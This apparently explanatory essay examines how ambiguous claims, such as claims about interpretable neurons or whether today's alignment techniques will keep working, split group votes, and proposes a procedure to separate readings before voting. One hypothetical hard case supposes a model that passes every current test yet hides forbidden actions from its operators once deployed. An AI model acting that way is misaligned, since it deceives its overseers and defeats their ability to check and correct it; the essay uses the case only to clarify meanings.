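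A third reading is that a short description can predict what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds, because passages that activate a Colorado neuron are easy to tell from random text but might be harder to tell from passages that activate a Utah neuron.

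The output, job and prediction readings don't entail one another. A neuron may have one job that no short description captures, and a neuron with two jobs may be easy to predict from a description that lists both. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have one job, or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some have several unrelated jobs.

A stricter version of the prediction reading would require descriptions to work in unfamiliar situations. The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that safety researchers need this, because they hope to anticipate problems before anyone has seen them. The critic suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on malicious prompts and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Tigges and colleagues have some evidence on new text, since their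 agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This shows that a description identifies what activates a neuron most strongly, but not that it covers everything the neuron will respond to. The strict reading therefore deserves less credence than the ordinary one.

None of these readings implies that we can understand a whole network. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, leaving 7.8%, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this count left out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the activations.

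The pseudonymous author also tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore simpler when measured by share and more complicated when measured by number. The number is the relevant measure for a person who wants to follow everything a model does for one token.

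Understanding neurons may also matter less than being able to use them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer choosing a harm detector would need that comparison and could ignore the 90%.

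Some of the disagreement about neurons is therefore verbal, since people who accept all these measurements can still differ over whether to call neurons understandable. But people also disagree about why one neuron responds to several things, which is a factual question. According to the theory of superposition, a network that runs out of neurons uses the same one for unrelated concepts, provided they don't interfere with each other. Knowing one thing a neuron responds to would then be almost no help in predicting the others. Cammarata thinks that a neuron instead starts by responding to one thing and expands to related ones. Researchers could test this by showing people one thing a neuron responds to and asking them to pick another from a list. If they did no better than chance, that would support superposition.

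The test wouldn't settle the conceptual question of what makes two jobs "related". Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last jobs would probably call them unrelated, but someone who had watched the neuron during training would see how one led to the other.

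## How to separate the readings before a vote

If an organizer puts any of those four claims to a vote as it stands, voters can read it in different ways. The published average can then include different votes from people who agree and identical votes from people who disagree.

Suppose five people each state a probability for "Model M is aligned".

| Voter | Reading the voter has in mind | Credence in the narrow reading | Credence in the wide reading | Vote |
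|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | Narrow | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Raj | Wide | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sol | Both, with equal weight | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Tess | Wide | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Uma | Narrow | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

Pia and Raj appear to be 50 percentage points apart, although they have the same opinion of M. Sol, Tess and Uma appear to be unanimous, but Tess gives the wide reading 0.65 and Uma gives it 0.1. The average vote is 0.65. If the organizer had asked about each reading separately, the averages would have been 0.85 for the narrow one and 0.39 for the wide one. A company planning to use M for new tasks would then have learned that four of the five expect it to fail somewhere.

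### How much of the spread comes from the readings

If voters also report which reading they had in mind, we can divide the spread of their votes into two parts. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. According to the law of total variance,

Var(V) = Var(E[V | R]) + E[Var(V | R)],

where V is a person's vote and R is the reading that person had in mind. The first term on the right measures how far the average vote differs from one reading to another. The second is the variance among people who share a reading, averaged over all the voters.

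Suppose three people who read the claim narrowly vote 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and three who read it broadly vote 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The two groups average 0.9 and 0.4, each 0.25 away from the overall mean of 0.65, so the variance between the groups is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within each group is about 0.0017 for the first and 0.0267 for the second, which averages 0.0142. The total variance is 0.0767, and about four fifths of it comes from the difference between the groups.

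This doesn't prove that the wording caused four fifths of the spread, because people who think first of untested situations may also be more worried about M in general. Suppose the three who had the wide reading in mind would have given the narrow one only 0.7 on average. Then different opinions of M account for 20 of the 50 points between the groups, and the wording accounts for the other 30. An organizer can separate the two effects by asking everyone about both readings, or avoid the problem by assigning each voter a reading at random.

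Sol, Tess and Uma cast identical votes, so the law has no spread to divide and can't reveal their disagreement. To see it, the organizer has to ask for a separate credence for each reading, which means finding the readings first.

### Whether a clairvoyant could answer

A quick check is to imagine someone who knows every fact, including facts about the future, and ask whether that person could answer without first asking what we mean. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call this the clairvoyance test and credit it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, although decision analysts had used imaginary clairvoyants this way before him.

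"Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails the test because countries now rarely declare war and instead announce "special military operations". "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" also fails. When a question fails, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower ones. For example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" could be replaced with questions such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

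A claim can include a date and a price and still be open to several readings. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil describes a 2016 bet that, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the deadline approached, the two bettors found that they had not defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the food away. They appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the decision after making it.

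The bet also shows why we have to apply the test to possible situations besides the one we expect. If every restaurant in London had served cultured meat by 2021, nobody would have asked what "restaurant" meant. Metaculus therefore advises writers to imagine borderline cases and to say what should happen if a data source disappears. It doesn't report how much this helps.

For a conceptual thesis, the clairvoyant must also have finished all the relevant reasoning. If she would still have to ask what "free will" means, at least some of Nora's doubt is about the wording. The test is less useful for "mice are conscious", because Chalmers and Dennett disagree about whether she would need to ask what "conscious" means.

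### Kinds of unclear wording

A checklist can help an organizer find readings they might otherwise miss. Regan, Colyvan and Burgman published a well-known checklist in 2002 for ecologists, who often have to rely on words like "endangered". *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes four main types of linguistic uncertainty and how to deal with them. All four appear in the claim "alignment techniques that work today will keep working on much more capable models".

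| Type | Where it appears in the claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Much more capable" has no sharp boundary | Define the term, with numbers if possible |
| Context dependence | "Work" may require more of a model that runs a power station than of one that drafts emails | Describe the setting |
| Ambiguity | "Keep working" may or may not allow developers to adjust the techniques | State each meaning separately |
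| Missing detail | The claim names no techniques, models or dates | Add them |

Of the types in the table, only context dependence was missing from the earlier comparison of ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail. Knol and colleagues describe a study of how very fine particles in the air might cause heart problems. The researchers told the experts to assume that the particles do cause them, so that nobody's answer would include doubt about whether they do. Even slight rewording has changed experts' numerical answers by 4 to 15%.

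Regan, Colyvan and Burgman also included scientific terms whose meaning is unsettled in ways nobody has noticed yet, as "heavier than" was before Newton. Nobody can put those readings on a checklist in advance.

### Discussion between two rounds

Voters can find readings that an organizer has missed. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a way to collect numerical judgements that gives them a chance to do so. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with decisions about biosecurity, and refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency began in 2011. The letters stand for four steps:

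- **Investigate:** each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate.
- **Discuss:** the experts see one another's anonymous estimates and talk about them with a facilitator.
- **Estimate:** each expert privately gives a second estimate.
- **Aggregate:** the researchers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up different interpretations and bring out evidence. The experts don't have to agree at the end. When the question asks for a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then their best guess, so that they don't start from their best guess and stay too close to it.

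In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tried this with 76 people who forecast events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the 14 questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which seems to have made the first answers to them vary widely. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall.

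For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a standard two-minute survey would find on a particular reef. The answer was 0.14 on average. After the discussion, two people's estimates moved more than 20 starfish closer to the truth. Hemming and colleagues write that reduced ambiguity is the usual explanation for gains of that size. But the discussion also corrected errors unrelated to wording, such as one participant's belief that the reef was near a different town. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some people may have improved just by thinking again.

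*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports another test, in which 25 people judged whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Their average Brier penalty fell by 0.03 after discussion (95% interval 0.01 to 0.04). Here too everyone joined the discussion, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from clearer wording, new arguments or a second attempt.

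These judgements were part of a larger project called repliCATS. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) explain that the project's website defined terms such as "successful replication", but warn that differences in interpretation can be "difficult or impossible to completely eliminate". They therefore encouraged participants to write down how they understood the terms, which let colleagues see any remaining differences.

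Greater agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than greater accuracy that the discussion cleared up misunderstandings. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* contains experts' scores for how well African animals and plants persist under different uses of land. The standard error of the scores was lower in the second round, after discussion, for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores. The discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, but people may also have deferred to confident colleagues.

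Organizers can also produce agreement by making a claim weaker. *Evaluation of upper extremity neurorehabilitation using technology* describes a panel that at first failed to agree on detailed and sometimes ambiguous statements about how to assess patients' arms. The organizers then made the statements clearer and more generic. Clearer wording helps people answer the same question, but more generic wording may win votes only because it rules out less.

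### Shared glossaries

Organizers who use the same terms repeatedly can save work by sharing definitions. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of the company Parallel worked with Metaculus users to create the AI Forecasting Dictionary for this purpose. Parallel's *Guidelines* recommend that each entry contain a definition, examples and non-examples.

The entry for "automatable" shows why a definition is worth checking. A job counts as automatable if a machine can outperform the median employee, even if the machine costs up to 10,000 times as much. Many people would assume that the machine had to be cheaper. As of 2019, the dictionary listed elevator operator as an example and ambulance driver as a non-example.

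Non-examples matter because people can accept the same definition and still apply it differently, as the LEAP panelists did even with several pages of description. Some entries also list ambiguous examples, so readers know that the definition doesn't settle those cases.

Definitions change, so forecasters can tag a prediction with the version of the dictionary they used. If they depart from its definition of a word, they mark the word with "^", as in "human-level^". For broad terms such as "AGI", Parallel's *Open Problems* discusses choosing one definition or numbering several, as AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on. Numbering suits a vote better, because people can give the claim a separate credence under each definition without first arguing over which one to use.

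The dictionary never got past an early version that its creators describe as unstable. Any glossary is also limited because people look up words they don't know, and most voters will think they know what "aligned" means.

### A procedure

These tools can be combined into a procedure for any claim that a group wants to vote on:

1. Before any discussion, each voter writes down what the claim means and describes a situation in which it would be false.
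2. The organizer groups the paraphrases into readings, then uses the four types of unclear wording to look for others.
3. The group restates each reading without the disputed words, as in Chalmers's method of elimination.
4. The group tries hard cases, which are situations where two readings might give different answers. If someone who knew everything about a case would still have to ask what a reading meant, the group returns to step 2.
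5. Each voter privately gives a credence for every reading, discusses the results with the others, and then privately answers again.
6. For any reading, a voter may answer "too unclear" or "no fact of the matter" instead of giving a number.
7. The organizer publishes the wording of each reading with the spread of credences in it and the number of people who rejected it.

In step 5, voters who find a single number arbitrary can add a range, such as "80%, give or take 10", a format that Lyon discusses. They should give a separate range for each reading.

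| Step | Where the idea comes from | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paraphrase | The written interpretations in repliCATS | In use, but its effect is unknown |
| 2. List the readings | Regan, Colyvan and Burgman's types | Only proposed as a way to prepare a vote |
| 3. Ban the disputed words | Chalmers | Only proposed, with philosophical examples |
| 4. Try hard cases | The clairvoyance test, Metaculus and the AI Forecasting Dictionary | In use, but its effect is unknown |
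| 5. Give each reading a credence, in two rounds | The IDEA protocol, for the two rounds | Two rounds improved accuracy, in studies without a comparison group; separate credences are only proposed |
| 6. Allow "unclear" | The PhilPapers survey | In use, but its effect is unknown |
| 7. Publish by reading | The arithmetic of pooled votes | Only proposed |

The best experimental support for separating the readings before a vote comes from surveys in which interviewers were free to explain their questions. But those interviewers had official definitions to explain, and "aligned" has none.

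The procedure as a whole is untested. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some voters to it and giving the rest an ordinary vote. Since they couldn't measure accuracy for a conceptual thesis, they could show everyone the published results and a new hard case, then ask them to predict how particular voters would judge the case. If the procedure works, people should predict better from its results than from those of the ordinary vote.

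### The procedure applied to one claim

Suppose seven people vote on "alignment techniques that work today will keep working on much more capable models". Their paraphrases differ in several ways, some of which are easy to settle. They agree that "today" means December 2026, that "alignment techniques" means the methods developers now use to train models to behave as intended, and that a "much more capable" model is one that could replace the best human AI researchers. They agree to assume that someone will build such models, so that nobody lowers their credence because progress might stop.

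Three readings remain, which they restate without "alignment" or "work":

- **Tests:** models trained with today's methods will do what their operators ask in developers' current tests, at least as reliably as models do now.
- **Unchanged:** models trained with today's methods will do what their operators ask in those tests and everywhere else, at least as reliably as models do now.
- **Adapted:** today's methods, adjusted if necessary, will produce models that meet the "unchanged" standard.

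Two hard cases show that these readings differ. In the first, a model passes every current test but often hides forbidden actions from its operators once it is in use, so the tests reading is true and the unchanged reading is false. In the second, people can no longer judge the models' work, so developers replace the human graders in today's methods with AI graders, and the models behave well everywhere. If today's methods would have failed without that change, the adapted reading is true and the unchanged reading is false.

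The table shows their hypothetical votes on the original sentence and then their credences in each reading. For simplicity, nobody changes their mind about the techniques between the two steps.

| Voter | Reading the voter first had in mind | First vote | Tests | Unchanged | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Tests | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Bo | Tests | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Cem | Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
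| Dina | Unchanged | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Eli | Adapted | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Fay | Adapted | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gus | None | Unclear | 0.80 | 0.15 | Unclear |

The six numerical votes average 0.48. By the law of total variance, differences between the readings account for about 76% of the variance in the votes, and so for most of the apparent split between optimists and pessimists. Ada and Cem voted 0.85 and 0.20, yet their credences differ by at most five percentage points on any reading. Bo and Eli both voted 0.75, but Bo gives the adapted reading 0.30 and Eli gives it 0.75.

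After the procedure, everyone is within five points of 0.80 on the tests reading and within five points of 0.15 on the unchanged reading, so the voters have little reason to keep debating whether today's methods will be enough unchanged. They disagree about whether developers can adapt those methods successfully. Three people give this at least 0.70 and three give it 0.30 or less. The average of 0.50 matches nobody's opinion, so the organizer should publish the two clusters.

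The organizer can also check whether each voter's credences are consistent. The unchanged reading entails both of the others, so a consistent voter can't give it a higher credence than either of them. All the voters pass this check. If someone had failed, the organizer could have asked whether they had misread the wording or made a mistake about probability.

Gus still finds the adapted reading unclear, because developers might replace a method piece by piece until none of the original is left. If the others think this is likely, they can divide the reading again, perhaps by asking separately about methods that still rely on human judgements. Otherwise the organizer can publish the reading as it stands and report that one of the seven rejected it.

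### When a precise version misses the point

Someone might object that the voters cared about whether future AI will be safe, and that the procedure gave them three narrower claims instead. Gil distinguishes ambiguous forecasting questions, which leave it unclear how to judge the outcome, from misaligned ones, which may be clear but fail to cover what the person asking wanted to know.

One example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it because the details were secret. The contract therefore resolved as No, and the traders who had been right about the launch lost their money. People who wanted to know about a launch probably still got useful forecasts, because the traders seem to have expected that any launch would be confirmed.

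The tests reading has the same weakness as a substitute for the unchanged reading. Ada gives the tests reading 0.85 and the unchanged reading 0.20. If she learned that the models had passed, her credence in the unchanged reading would rise only to 0.20/0.85, or about 0.24, so a pass would reassure her very little. If they failed, it would fall to zero. Before a group adopts an operationalization (a version of the claim that a named observation would settle), it can ask voters how much each possible result would change their minds about the original reading.

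The procedure doesn't require an operationalization, however. "Everywhere else" in the unchanged reading covers situations that nobody will ever observe, but the voters can still give the reading a credence because they all understand it the same way. A group that also wants to score forecasts can add several observable questions, each covering part of the reading. Gil recommends this but warns that people have limited attention and may skip questions that seem far from the one they care about.

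He also points out that a looser question can be better if people trust whoever will judge it, because the judge can follow its spirit when the precise wording would give an absurd result. Metaculus's Resolution Councils use this approach. It works less well for a vote on a conceptual thesis, since voters may disagree about what the claim's spirit is.

### When to stop listing readings

A group can't separate every possible reading before it votes, because almost any word allows further distinctions. For example, "at least as reliably" could refer to the number of failures or to how serious they are.

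Fortunately, the possible error from merging two readings has a limit. If A and B are two readings, a person's credences in them must satisfy

|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(A and B have different truth values).

A voter's credences in two readings can differ by no more than the probability that one reading is true and the other false, because every possibility in which both are true adds the same amount to each credence. If she sees only a 2% chance that counting failures and weighing their seriousness will give different answers, her credences can't differ by more than two percentage points, and she can ignore the distinction. The narrow and wide readings of "Model M is aligned" have a 50% chance of differing, so they need separate credences. For a rare disaster, the group should compare the limit with the credence itself.

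The group can also ignore a distinction that wouldn't change anyone's decision. A company that would reject M for any serious failure doesn't need a separate credence for each kind.

The rule doesn't work for readings nobody has thought of. Voters can reduce this problem by reporting any situation the list doesn't seem to cover. The organizer can date the list and reopen it when someone reports such a situation.

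### What the work costs

A full discussion takes time. Fraser and colleagues report that groups in the repliCATS workshops averaged just under 30 minutes per claim, even with training materials and a website already in place. The guide by Hemming and colleagues allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for one group to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. People may also drop out. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants left after the first round, most because they had too much other work.

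The work is manageable if organizers don't use every step for every claim. An organizer can first ask a handful of people for paraphrases, which takes a few minutes. If the paraphrases match and people agree on a few hard cases, an ordinary vote is probably enough. AI models can help find unclear wording, as Bosse and colleagues' ambiguity checker did. However, models given only the text of Polymarket contracts were poor at predicting which ones would lead to disputes.

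A survey of thousands of people can't include a discussion among all of them, but a small group can carry out the first four steps beforehand, and the survey can then present the finished readings. If three readings would make the survey too long, the organizer can assign each respondent one at random. Each reading then gets fewer answers, and the results no longer show how one person's credences in the different readings relate to each other, but respondents assigned the same reading have all answered the same question.

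The seven voters would spend half an hour each on the claim about alignment techniques, or three and a half hours in total. That is too much time for a casual poll, but not much if a company will use the result to decide whether to release a model.
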